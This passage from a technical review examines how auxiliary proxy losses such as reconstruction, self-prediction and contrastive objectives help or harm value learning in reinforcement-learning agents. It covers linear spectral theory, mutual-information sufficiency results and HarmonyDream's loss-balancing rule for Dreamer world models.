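I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and C is the capacity of the latent. Suppose the background carries 10 bits, the reward-relevant variables carry 2 bits unrelated to the background, and the latent can hold 10 bits. The latent must leave out at least 2 of the 12 bits. The bound doesn't determine which ones, but in the linear example this depends on the loss weights.

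Widening the latent z to two dimensions lets it store both b and s, and the reconstruction loss alone is then enough to make it store s. With k independent background variables of variance 9, z needs k + 1 dimensions before the reconstruction loss makes it store the block.

Extra width may also remove the benefit of an auxiliary loss, though. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proves that linear regression tasks stop helping one another once the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks. An auxiliary loss would then neither help nor harm. This result may not carry over to deep networks, since *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found that greater capacity reduced interference and increased positive transfer.

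### A difference in scale

Now suppose the background fills N identical pixels, while s is still one number. A latent that stores b explains 9N units of variance, so the reward weight must exceed

w = 9N − 1

A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values. If the background fills them all and s is one more number, the threshold is 110,591. The background contains no more information than before, since one number still reconstructs all of it, but the loss counts the same error 12,288 times.

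Averaging the reconstruction error over the N + 1 values, instead of summing it, changes the threshold to (9N − 1)/(N + 1), which is just under 9 for this image. This removes the effect of image size but not of variance, so with w = 1 the one-dimensional latent still stores the background. Dreamer's losses have a similar imbalance, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses a "harmonious loss" that rebalances the observation and reward terms during training.

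With a two-dimensional latent, the best solution stores both variables at any positive w, but scale can still affect how soon training reaches that solution. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the ones most useful for classification last. If training stops early, the latent can seem to lack capacity.

In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) studied a Dreamer-style world model on images that mixed a high-variance distractor with a few slowly changing task variables. A linear predictor could recover the task variables from the image with an R² of about 0.85 (1 would be perfect). Reconstruction initially dominated the latent. As Vakalis raised the weight of a head that predicted the task variables from the latent, the R² for recovering them from it rose from 0.547 to 0.877. The distractor could still be recovered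 too, which suggests that the problem had been the weighting of the losses rather than the latent's capacity.

Increasing a target's weight only helps the latent capture information the target contains. When Vakalis trained the value head on a single number that combined four task variables, the latent captured little of the full set (R² of 0.10), and increasing the weight on that target did not add the missing variables. A target containing all four variables raised the R² to 0.765.

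In another of Vakalis's environments, a hidden coefficient determined how each observation depended on the previous one. Knowing it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and none of five models trained on prediction alone learned it. When Vakalis added a head that predicted the coefficient directly, the same architecture learned it in one of two runs (R² of 0.78). The other run memorised its training episodes until Vakalis increased the head's weight tenfold. This was an exploratory test in one synthetic environment, but it shows that a model with enough capacity and data to learn a variable can still fail to learn it because the loss barely depends on it.

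The decisive information can also be rare in time. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, had world models for Atari games imagine 60 steps, then replaced some of the imagined transitions with real ones and measured how much the error in the predicted return fell. They compared three ways of choosing the same number of transitions, across 44 combinations of model and game:

| Transitions replaced | Median share of return error removed |
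|---|---|
| Those around a reward or the end of an episode | 70% |
| Random ones | 17% |
| Those with the largest squared pixel error | 15% |

The models predicted the event frames about as accurately as other frames, so the pixel loss gave little indication of where the harmful mistakes were. The squared error may be part of the cause, because a model trained on it predicts an average over possible next frames, which can blur out an uncertain event. In the game Freeway, a model trained with squared error reproduced 9% of reward events at the right step. A diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame, reproduced 94% after training on the same data for fewer updates.

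### Gradient conflict

Let u be the gradient of the reward-driven loss with respect to the encoder's weights, and let v be the weighted gradient of the proxy:

u = ∇L_RL and v = λ ∇L_aux

One step of joint training changes the weights by −α(u + v). For a small step, the change in L_RL is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

ΔL_RL ≈ u · (−α(u + v)) = −α ( ‖u‖² + u · v )

Without the proxy, the loss would fall by α‖u‖². The proxy therefore speeds up progress on the reward-driven loss when u · v is positive and slows it down when u · v is negative. The negative case is gradient conflict. Writing ψ for the angle between the two gradients gives

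ΔL_RL ≈ −α ‖u‖ ( ‖u‖ + ‖v‖ cos ψ )

If v is ten times as long as u, a cosine of −0.05 between them halves the progress on the reward-driven loss, and any cosine below −0.1 makes that loss rise. A large v can thus cancel or reverse progress even when it only slightly opposes u. Changing λ changes the length of v but not the sign of u · v.

The gradients of a proxy loss and a reward loss can conflict often. In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to shop online with two losses, one from the task reward and one that moved the agent towards a teacher's choices. The two gradients conflicted in 48.2% of the mini-batches in one training log.

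However, a negative cosine describes only one point in training, so it doesn't prove lasting harm. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-parameter example in which the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both gradients push θ upwards. At θ = 5, they push in opposite directions with equal force, so training on the sum stops there, with a main loss of 25. The harm lasts because no value of θ minimizes both losses. A network with enough parameters may be able to minimize both, and then the conflict may only slow training.

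The derivation also assumes a tiny step of plain gradient descent on a fixed batch. Optimisers such as AdamW use momentum and rescale each parameter's gradient, which can change the direction of the step. In TD learning the targets also move, so a lower loss on the current batch does not guarantee a higher return.

Conflict between gradients can be useful. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, may oppose the main gradient and still improve results on new data by reducing overfitting. In *ForkMerge* (2023), Jiang, Chen and colleagues use this example to explain why they found no strong correlation between gradient cosine and the benefit of auxiliary tasks in image recognition. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also found almost no correlation between the amount of conflict and generalisation. In reinforcement learning, *Investigating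 Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the cosine failed to distinguish useful auxiliary tasks from less useful ones.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients is still of some use. When Du and colleagues trained one network to recognise two kinds of image, the cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two breeds of sled dog, than for unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. Joint training hurt accuracy on the unrelated pairs.

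A lack of conflict doesn't prove that the proxy is safe either. In the linear example with w below 8, the two gradients oppose each other while the latent holds a mixture of b and s. Once it holds only b, z doesn't help predict the reward, so the reward head's weight on z falls to zero and no reward gradient reaches the encoder. The gradients then no longer conflict, even though the latent has lost the block.

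### Proxies that discard what the value needs

Some proxies can fail even with unlimited capacity, perfect optimisation and data that cover every state. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved this for two common types of proxy.

One type of proxy loss trains the encoder to maximise the information that the current latent gives about a later latent, without taking the action into account. The counterexample has four states and two actions, which the data-collecting policy chooses equally often. Under this policy, two of the states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, but the agent must take different actions in them to reach the reward. The encoder can give both states the same latent without making the proxy loss worse. A policy that sees only this latent can't tell the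 two states apart, and it earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy.

The other type, inverse prediction, keeps whatever helps to identify which action led from one state to the next. It can ignore anything outside the agent's control, even information the agent needs, such as the colour of a traffic light when driving a car. Adding a reward-prediction loss doesn't always fix this, because the representation can still merge two states that give the same reward now but lead to different rewards later.

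These proxies allow the encoder to merge states but don't require it, so in joint training the reward gradient can separate the states again without raising the proxy loss. Losses that train the encoder to be invariant are stricter. CURL's contrastive loss, for example, matches randomly altered copies of an image and is lowest when the alteration doesn't affect the encoder's output. Suppose the robot arm must put red blocks in one bin and green blocks in another. If the alteration changes colours at random, any colour information in z makes the matching pair less similar, so the loss pushes the encoder to remove it.

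Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, describe several of these alterations, called augmentations, and each can erase something different:

- Grayscale and colour jitter hide or scramble colour.
- Cutout covers a patch of the image, which may contain the block.
- Random crop keeps only part of the frame. With an 84-by-84 crop from a 100-by-100 image, there are 17 possible horizontal positions, and only one includes the leftmost column. An object in the centre is always visible.

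The same augmentation can help when the task doesn't depend on what it hides. Laskin and colleagues applied random crop without a contrastive loss in simulated control tests, and it was among the most effective augmentations.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, warned that colour invariance can hurt performance on tasks such as telling red cars from yellow ones. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour jitter left less colour information in the representation and lowered accuracy in recognising flowers and food.

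A jumping game in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the same failure in control. The agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Data augmentation that randomised colours made the agent treat the two alike, and it generalised worse. For this reason, *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) leaves out random colour changes in games where colour has meaning.

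### Telling the causes apart

A designer can check whether a feature is missing from z by freezing the encoder and training a small predictor, called a probe, to recover the feature. If the probe fails, a few changes to training can help identify the cause. The table lists the results to expect under each mechanism.

| Cause | Wider latent | Larger reward weight | Separate encoder for the reward-driven loss |
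|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The feature returns | The feature returns, but other content disappears | The feature returns |
| Scale | Little change | The feature returns, and other content can remain | The feature returns |
| Gradient conflict | May reduce the conflict | Learning speeds up | The slowdown disappears |
| Required invariance | No change | The feature returns only if the proxy loss gets worse | The feature returns if this encoder sees unaltered images |

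A real case may fit more than one row, since a large proxy loss also worsens conflict and determines what a small latent stores. Using a separate encoder also removes the help the proxy was supposed to provide. If performance is still poor with a separate encoder, the proxy is probably not the main problem.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative transfer, which a sweep over λ can tell apart. Negative transfer is weak if the auxiliary task hurts at one weight but may help at another, and strong if it hurts at every positive weight they consider. Scale alone can't explain strong negative transfer, because a smaller λ would have fixed a scale problem.

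### When a proxy does no harm

These mechanisms need not reduce the final return if the latent has ample capacity and the proxy's features include everything the task needs. Vakalis tested a control task in which every image showed all four necessary variables. Reconstruction alone put all four into the latent, and adding a value head added no others. An agent with a single reward signal earned at least 90% of the return of one trained on a full set of value targets.

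The proxy's target has to carry information that is useful for the task. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), agents had to keep track of a hidden state. Predicting the symbol emitted at the current step added nothing on two of the tasks and could lower the reward. On a harder task, the environment displayed an extra symbol that helped to reveal the state. Agents that saw this symbol without predicting it earned a reward of 0.90, and agents that also learned to predict it earned 0.93. Prediction helped more under conditions outside the training range, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

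Rakelly and colleagues proved that a representation keeps what the task needs, whatever the reward, if its proxy objective maximises the information that the current latent and action together give about the next latent. The guarantee requires the encoder to keep everything predictable about the environment, including predictable distractors, so the latent needs room for those too. *StarWM* (2026) notes that, in practice, reconstruction overemphasises irrelevant detail, while losses that avoid reconstruction can miss key information.

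## Which proxy losses does theory say are compatible with value learning?

Linear theory predicts that reconstruction works better than latent self-prediction when the proxy loss alone trains the encoder, but that self-prediction works better when TD learning also trains it. In the second case, self-prediction allows a solution with no value error, which reconstruction can rule out. Experiments with deep networks have only partly confirmed these predictions.

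### Three losses in a linear network

In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) consider an environment with n states and an agent that follows a fixed policy. Row i of the transition matrix P gives the probability of each next state from state i. Each observation is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 elsewhere.

The encoder is a matrix Φ with n rows and k columns, where k is smaller than n. Each row is the latent state for one state of the environment. Each column is a feature, a function that assigns a number to every state. A second layer of weights sits on top of the encoder: F predicts the next latent state, Ψ decodes it into an observation, and w turns a latent state into a value. If the data cover all states equally, the three losses are, up to a constant factor,

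L_rec = ‖ΦFΨ − P‖²

L_self = ‖ΦF − sg(PΦ)‖²

L_TD = ‖Φw − sg(r + γPΦw)‖²

The bars denote the sum of squared entries, r lists the expected reward in each state, and PΦ is the average latent state one step later. Only L_TD contains the reward. The network's output is linear in the observation, but the encoder and the second layer train together, so the model must still learn its features, as a deep network does.

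### Why self-prediction does not collapse

An encoder that outputs zero everywhere makes L_self zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that training avoids this solution when the predictor F learns much faster than the encoder and a stop-gradient holds the target fixed.

Let E = ΦF − PΦ be the prediction error. A fast predictor is always at its least-squares optimum for the current encoder, which means that the error is orthogonal to every feature:

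ΦᵀE = 0

With the target fixed, small gradient steps move the encoder in the direction

dΦ/dt = −E Fᵀ

The matrix ΦᵀΦ holds the squared lengths of the features and the inner products between them. Its rate of change is

d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = −(ΦᵀE)Fᵀ − F(EᵀΦ) = 0

The features can therefore rotate together, but they can't shrink to zero or merge. If the gradient also flows through the target, the same calculation gives −2EᵀE, so the features keep shrinking as long as any prediction error remains.

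This guarantee still allows one feature to become constant. Every row of P sums to 1, so a constant feature is perfectly predictable. An encoder with only one feature can therefore become constant and lose all information about the state. With more features, the others must stay distinct from the constant one and can still distinguish states.

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions on 100 randomly generated environments with two features each. The features stayed nearly orthogonal when both conditions held, but began to collapse when the team removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the optimal predictor. Larger learning rates also caused partial collapse, although the features still captured some of the transition structure.

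A model can also escape collapse without a fast predictor. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studied self-supervised models outside reinforcement learning whose predictor and encoder learn at the same rate. Near the collapsed solution, one term in the encoder's gradient makes a feature grow and another makes it shrink. The feature escapes if the ratio of growth to decay is above 1. In the paper's linear model, growth is proportional to the predictor's weights and decay to their square, so halving the initial weights doubles the ratio. The predictor's initial weights are decisive because they hardly change while the encoder is still close to collapse. The predicted boundary between collapse and escape matched the results of more than 800 configurations on tabular data.

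### Features and the transition matrix

Avoiding collapse doesn't ensure that the features are useful. What they retain depends on the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector e is a function of the state whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple of its current value:

Pe = μe

If the eigenvalue μ is close to 1, the function changes slowly. If μ is 0, the function's current value gives no information about its average at the next step.

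Tang and colleagues proved that when P is symmetric and the features start orthogonal with unit length, self-prediction never decreases ‖ΦᵀPΦ‖². When the features are eigenvectors of P, this quantity is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so the k features that maximize it are the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Training may not reach them. In a two-state example, a feature that starts near the eigenvector with the smaller absolute eigenvalue never reaches the one with the larger. If P isn't symmetric, the quantity can fall, and in one three-state example it hardly improved. Adding a second encoder that predicts backwards in time fixed the problem in that example.

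Voelcker and colleagues dropped the symmetry assumption and proved that if all eigenvalues are real and positive, any set of eigenvectors other than the top k is unstable under self-prediction, so a small disturbance makes the encoder leave it. Reconstruction instead favours the top singular vectors of P. These come in pairs of different functions, u and v, where the expected next value of v is a multiple of u.

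Pv = σu

The encoder keeps the functions u with the largest σ, which give the best possible approximation of P with k features. When P is symmetric, the two losses favour the same features.

TD learning also picks up the structure of P. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, first looked at a value function stored as a table. The part of its error that lies along an eigenvector shrinks in proportion to

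exp(−(1 − γμ)t)

With γ = 0.9, after 10 units of training time, 37% of the error remains along an eigenvector with μ = 1, but only 0.4% remains along one with μ = 0.5. The remaining error therefore lies mostly along the slowest-changing functions, even if the environment gives no reward. Monte Carlo learning, which trains on complete returns, shrinks every part of the error at the same rate, so it does not produce this alignment.

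Lyle and Rowland then added many value heads to a shared encoder and held the heads' weights fixed. Without reward, the features turned towards the top eigenvectors but also shrank towards zero. Predicting returns for many random reward functions prevented the shrinkage. On Atari, this auxiliary task generally worked well where rewards were sparse, including in Montezuma's Revenge, but it was unstable in Seaquest. Fixing the heads matters to the theory, because when the heads could also learn, one feature in a small grid world first resembled a slowly changing eigenvector and later became the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue.

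So far P has averaged over the policy's actions, but self-prediction in practice usually takes the action as an input. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the difference. Suppose the robot arm's gripper is open (+1) or closed (−1), and one action toggles it while another leaves it alone. The gripper's state, as a ±1 function, has eigenvalue −1 under the first action and +1 under the second. If the policy chooses each action half the time, these eigenvalues average to 0, so keeping the gripper's state does not improve the self-prediction objective without the action. With the action as input, features are ranked by the average of their squared eigenvalues, which is 1 here, the largest possible value.

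The two rankings differ by the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, so action-conditional prediction ranks features higher when different actions affect them differently. The proof assumes a uniformly random policy and transition matrices that are symmetric and share their eigenvectors. In grid worlds and classic control tasks, the action-conditional loss also performed better overall with two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

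### Alone or combined with TD learning

Voelcker and colleagues base their case for using reconstruction alone on a 2019 result by Behzadian and colleagues. If the designer knows nothing about the reward, the top k singular vectors of the transition matrix P are the best k linear features for approximating the value function. Reconstruction finds these singular vectors, while self-prediction finds eigenvectors of P, which are often worse features when the two differ.

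The ranking changes when TD learning trains the same encoder. Suppose the reward is a combination of at most k eigenvectors. The value function is then a combination of the same eigenvectors, because

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

multiplies each one by 1/(1 − γμ) without changing its direction. An encoder that holds these eigenvectors can represent the value exactly, and neither L_TD nor L_self has a gradient there. Reconstruction generally does have one, unless the eigenvectors happen to lie within the span of the top k singular vectors.

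A two-state example with one feature shows the conflict. From state A the agent stays in A with probability 0.9. From state B it moves to A with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 in A and −4 in B. The expected next reward is

From A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5

From B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−4) = −2

Both are half the current reward, so the reward is an eigenvector with μ = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the value is r/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82 times the reward.

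If the single feature equals the reward, it predicts its own average next value exactly with F = 0.5 and gives the exact value with w = 1.82. But a linear decoder can't recover the next-state probabilities from this feature, because its output for B must be −4 times its output for A, and the true probabilities are positive in both cases. The reconstruction loss therefore pushes the feature towards the top singular vector, which is about 1 in A and 0.70 in B. With any positive weight on reconstruction, the combined loss can't settle where the value error is zero. Adding a bias term to the decoder would solve this small case, but a bias amounts to only one extra feature, and the conflict can return with more states.

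For self-prediction, Voelcker and colleagues proved only that a zero-error solution exists at which the gradient of the combined loss is zero. They did not prove that this solution is stable, so training might never reach it or might drift away from it.

### A persistent distractor

In the earlier capacity example, the latent kept the background because the background explained more pixel variance. In this linear model, which has no pixel observations, a background can also displace task features from the latent if it changes more slowly than they do.

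Suppose the state consists of two independent parts, each with values +1 and −1. The task part t keeps its value with probability 0.75 at each step, which gives it an eigenvalue of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The background part b keeps its value with probability 0.95, for an eigenvalue of 0.9. The reward equals t. The combined process has four states, and its eigenvalues are the products of those of the two parts:

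| Function of the state | Eigenvalue μ | Value per unit of reward, 1/(1 − 0.9μ) | Kept by the best two reward-blind features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Background b | 0.9 | 5.26 | Yes |
| Task t | 0.5 | 1.82 | No |
| Product tb | 0.45 | 1.68 | No |

This P is symmetric, so reconstruction and self-prediction both favour the constant and background features. The true value is 1.82t, but the best estimate from those features is 0 in every state. The missing value component is 1.82 times the reward component.

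The third column shows why slow features are a reasonable default. If the reward could point in any direction, slow functions would contribute most to the value because their rewards add up over many steps. This reasoning fails for a distractor because the reward has no component along it, however slowly it changes. Voelcker and colleagues proved a general version in which the background has enough slow functions to fill all k features, leaving only the average reward.

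Adding TD learning can rescue the task here. Let the two features be the constant and t, each scaled to unit length, and mix a small amount ε of the background into the second. With the predictor and the value weights at their optimum, the TD loss shrinks ε and self-prediction with weight λ makes it grow:

dε/dt = (0.2λ − 2.51) ε

The task feature therefore survives small disturbances if λ is below about 12.6. With reconstruction, the growth term is 0.56λ and the limit is about 4.5. Both limits scale with the square of the reward. If the reward were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the limits would be about 0.13 and 0.045, and λ = 1 would be enough to lose the task feature under either loss.

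The example also exposes a gap in Voelcker and colleagues' result about reconstruction. In their proof, the gradient of the reconstruction loss is zero only at the top singular vectors, but linear autoencoders also have saddle points at other sets of singular vectors. For a symmetric P, the constant and t form such a set, so reconstruction doesn't rule out the zero-error solution here, though it does in the asymmetric two-state example.

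### Tests with deep networks

Voelcker and colleagues tested their predictions on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 random seeds per setting. They added each proxy loss to a standard agent that learns a Q-function with a neural network. For the stand-alone tests, they trained the encoder with only the proxy loss.

| Prediction | Result on MinAtar |
|---|---|
| Self-prediction is the better auxiliary loss | It was better in three of five games |
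| Reconstruction is better alone | It was clearly better overall, and self-prediction learned no relevant features in several games |
| Self-prediction suffers less when the observations are scrambled | All methods suffered badly, though self-prediction recovered more in Seaquest and Freeway |
| Self-prediction is better with distractors | It had a small advantage in some games with random noise, but there was no clear winner with structured distractors |

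In Seaquest, reconstruction alone did much better than reconstruction combined with TD learning, and about as well as self-prediction combined with TD. Seaquest has the sparsest rewards of the five games, so the value loss may have given the encoder little training signal. The linear theory doesn't cover this effect because it describes where training can converge, not how quickly a rare reward produces useful features.

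The scrambling test multiplied each observation by a random invertible matrix. In the linear model, this changes only the coordinates of the solutions of self-prediction and TD learning, while reconstruction has to rebuild the scrambled observation and may favour different features. But the agents' networks began with a convolutional layer, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related. Scrambling destroys that relation whichever loss is used, and performance seemed to drop most for the agent without a proxy loss.

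As structured distractors, the team added two copies of Freeway, played with random actions, to each game's observation. This prevented learning altogether in several cases. The theory had predicted that self-prediction would have its clearest advantage with distractors present, so this is the theory's most important failure on MinAtar.

The team also ran 15 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each. Self-prediction performed much better on these tasks than on MinAtar, even when used alone, which contradicts the prediction that reconstruction makes better stand-alone features. With structured distractors, agents learned something useful in only seven of the 15 tasks. Self-prediction did better in three of those and worse in one. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that most of the gap between the two losses on these tasks comes from dense rewards and differences in the continuity of the observations,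 but they left a precise test to future work.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also found that the benefit of self-prediction depends on the environment, since it was crucial for learning in some and harmful in others. The paper suggests that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when the reward signal is uninformative.

The spectral theory has been more useful as a guide to design. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce overfitting in agents that train many times on each piece of experience. A common remedy subtracts each feature's mean and then penalises correlations between features. Subtracting the mean removes the constant eigenvector, so *R2R2* omits this step. Across 11 control tasks, with 20 updates per environment step, it improved the existing agent TD7 by about 22%. That figure measures the effect of the whole regulariser,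 so the gain can't be attributed to omitting mean subtraction alone. Song and colleagues also note that a network's bias terms could in principle restore the constant that mean subtraction removes.

### Fixed policies, linear networks and uniform data

The theory assumes a fixed policy, but an agent changes its policy constantly as it learns, and P and its eigenvectors change with it. A feature that is useless under the first policy may be essential under a later one. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption by training one encoder to predict the long-term future under many policies, using a TD version of the self-prediction loss. For an idealised form with linear predictors, they proved that the features don't collapse and that training minimises an upper bound on the error in evaluating those policies for any reward. Across 65 tasks, the full method matched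 or beat earlier methods that learn without rewards and receive a reward function only at test time.

The data must also cover all states equally. In practice, an agent's data come mostly from states its policy visits often, so errors there get more weight. The theory covers stochastic environments, but its models predict only an average next state, so it doesn't describe world models that represent several possible outcomes.

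Linearity is the hardest assumption to remove. Murphy lists convergence of self-prediction in the general nonlinear case as an open problem. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied TD learning alone, using nonlinear two-layer ReLU networks in a specially constructed family of environments whose rewards and transitions depend on hidden quadratic features. They proved that one informative TD update moves the network's hidden layer towards those features, even if the targets are still inaccurate. They also proved that this update improves prediction more than updating the output layer alone. The proof relies on fresh data from random actions at every update and includes no auxiliary loss, so it doesn't show whether a nonlinear network can safely combine TD learning with one.

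### Which objectives keep enough information

Rakelly and colleagues assume unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, but not linearity. They call a representation sufficient if it gives two states the same latent only when every action has the same optimal value in both. Q-learning on such a representation converges to the optimal policy. If states with the same latent shared only their optimal action, the representation could still express the optimal policy, but Q-learning wouldn't be guaranteed to find it.

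They compared three objectives, each a mutual information between latents z and actions a:

| Objective | Formula | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(z′; z, a) | Yes |
| State-only information | I(z′; z) | No |
| Inverse information | I(a; z′ given z) | No |

The proof for forward information first shows that if the latent and the action contain as much information as possible about future latents, they also contain as much as possible about the future return. The optimal value is an average of that return, so the latent must determine the optimal value.

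The state-only objective can fail when the policy toggles a gripper half the time. The gripper's current state then gives 0 bits of information about its next state, so an encoder can drop the gripper without lowering the objective, even if the arm must open it to earn a reward. The current state and the action together give 1 bit, because they determine the next state, so an encoder that maximizes forward information keeps the gripper.

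Rakelly and colleagues built a similar case into a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. When the paddle had a gripper that had to be open, a probe on the state-only representation recovered the gripper's state at about chance level. The agent learned to move under the fruit but opened or closed the gripper at random. In the version without a gripper, the inverse objective captured the fruit's position poorly because the agent doesn't control the fruit, and the agent trained on its representation learned more slowly and scored lower. In every case, forward information worked at least as well as training the encoder on the reward alone.

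Latent self-prediction doesn't automatically inherit this guarantee. Forward information is a difference between two entropies:

I(z′; z, a) = H(z′) − H(z′ given z, a)

Self-prediction reduces the second term, the uncertainty that remains after the prediction. Its loss does not encourage a large first term, the variety of the latents, so self-prediction needs protection against collapse. A contrastive loss addresses both terms, because the encoder must also tell the true next state apart from other states. Rakelly and colleagues used such a loss to train the forward encoder.

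A small latent trained with the forward objective can still omit the task variable. In the two-part example above, a one-bit latent that stores the background carries 0.71 bits of information about its own next value, while one that stores the task carries only 0.19. Since the latent can store only one of them, maximizing the forward objective selects the background and discards the only variable that affects the agent's reward.

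## Does reconstruction help or harm world-model agents?

The linear theory compares one proxy loss with another, but a Dreamer-style agent trains a single latent state on images, rewards and dynamics together. On benchmarks without added distractors, such an agent learns very little if it has neither a reconstruction loss nor a replacement for it. But reconstruction can slow learning when it outweighs the reward loss. Two agents from 2026 replace reconstruction with a different loss and perform about as well as Dreamer.

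### Raising the reward weight

The best evidence that reconstruction can do harm comes from HarmonyDream. Ma and colleagues ran most of their experiments on DreamerV2, the current version of Dreamer when they began. Their first tasks came from Meta-world, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, and included pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering in a screw.

With every loss weight set to 1, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss. Agents learned much faster when the reward weight w_r was raised to 10 and then to 100. The best weight was 100 for the lever task and 10 for the handle task.

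To separate the default reward weight's effect on the model from differences in exploration, the team trained agents with different weights on the same 250,000 recorded steps. They then gave each model 15 frames of an attempt in which the arm failed to lift a lever, and had it predict the next 35 frames from the actions alone. With the default w_r = 1, the model incorrectly predicted that the lever would move with the arm, and its reward predictions were also wrong. With w_r = 100, it predicted both the lever's behavior and the rewards correctly.

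The lever covers few pixels, so this mistake adds little to the reconstruction loss. An agent trained in a model that makes this mistake can learn that moving the arm is enough.

The team also trained a small network to recover the objects' true positions from the latent state, and it made smaller errors when the reward weight was higher. This suggests that the weight acts through the shared representation. The choice of optimiser also supports this explanation, because Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so multiplying the reward loss by 100 should hardly change the updates to the reward head itself.

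Dropping the observation loss altogether did not work either, as DreamerV2 did worse without it and its results varied widely between runs. Reconstructing images also seems to help the model predict rewards. With w_r = 100 in both cases, the mean squared error on held-out rewards was 0.379 with the observation loss and 0.416 without it. This is a modest difference from one offline comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that reconstruction only interferes with reward prediction.

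### HarmonyDream's balancing rule

Since the best weight varies from task to task, Ma and colleagues wanted the agent to set it automatically. The obvious method is to divide each loss by its own size, so that every loss contributes exactly 1. But the agent measures its losses on small batches, and one unusual batch would make the weights jump. HarmonyDream instead learns one slowly changing number σ for each of the observation, reward and dynamics losses:

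L = Σᵢ ( Lᵢ / σᵢ + log σᵢ )

The weight on each loss is 1/σᵢ. Without the logarithm, the optimiser could bring the total to zero by making every σᵢ enormous, which would switch off all the losses. With it, the best σᵢ is where the derivative is zero:

−E[Lᵢ] / σᵢ² + 1 / σᵢ = 0, so σᵢ = E[Lᵢ]

The weight therefore settles at the reciprocal of the average loss, so it can become too large when the loss is very small, as the reward loss often is. An average loss of 0.0001 would receive a weight of 10,000. On Quadruped Run, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run, this plain version weighted the reward loss too heavily. The dynamics loss diverged and performance suffered.

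The rectified version adds 1 inside the logarithm:

L = Σᵢ ( Lᵢ / σᵢ + log(1 + σᵢ) )

As σ approaches zero, log σ falls without limit, so the plain rule always gains by shrinking σ further when a loss is close to zero. By contrast, log(1 + σ) levels off at zero. Setting the derivative to zero again gives σᵢ² = E[Lᵢ](1 + σᵢ), and the weight becomes

1 / σᵢ = 2 / ( E[Lᵢ] + √( E[Lᵢ]² + 4 E[Lᵢ] ) )

| Average loss | Plain weight | Rectified weight | Loss after rectified weighting |
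|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.010 |

As a loss L approaches zero, its rectified weight grows roughly as 1/√L instead of 1/L. This makes the weighting more stable, but the losses are no longer exactly balanced. Losses of 100 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 10,000 before weighting and about 10 afterwards.

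Most of the benefit seems to come from balancing observations against rewards. When the dynamics weight was fixed at 1 and the rule set only the observation and reward weights, the agent did slightly worse than the full method but still clearly better than DreamerV2.

The rule uses only the size of each loss, which is a rough guide to its influence on the encoder. A loss can be large because the images contain noise that no model could predict, and its gradient may then be mostly noise too. Ma and colleagues leave it to future work to find better measures of each loss's contribution.

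### How much balancing gained

Ma and colleagues report that HarmonyDream raised success rates by 10 to 69 percentage points over Dreamer on visual robotic tasks, some of which include distractors. The gains were largest on tasks where small objects matter. In Meta-world's Assembly task, HarmonyDream succeeded in over 90% of attempts, while DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. On RLBench, another robot-arm benchmark, success rose by 28 points for pushing a button and by 50 points for reaching a target.

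The team also added the rule to DreamerV3 and tested it on Atari 100K, which gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Scores are normalised so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The mean score rose from 108% in the team's own run of DreamerV3 to 136.5%, a record at the time for agents that do not search ahead. About half of that increase came from one game, Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043. The median, which is less sensitive to a single game, rose from 42% to 67%.

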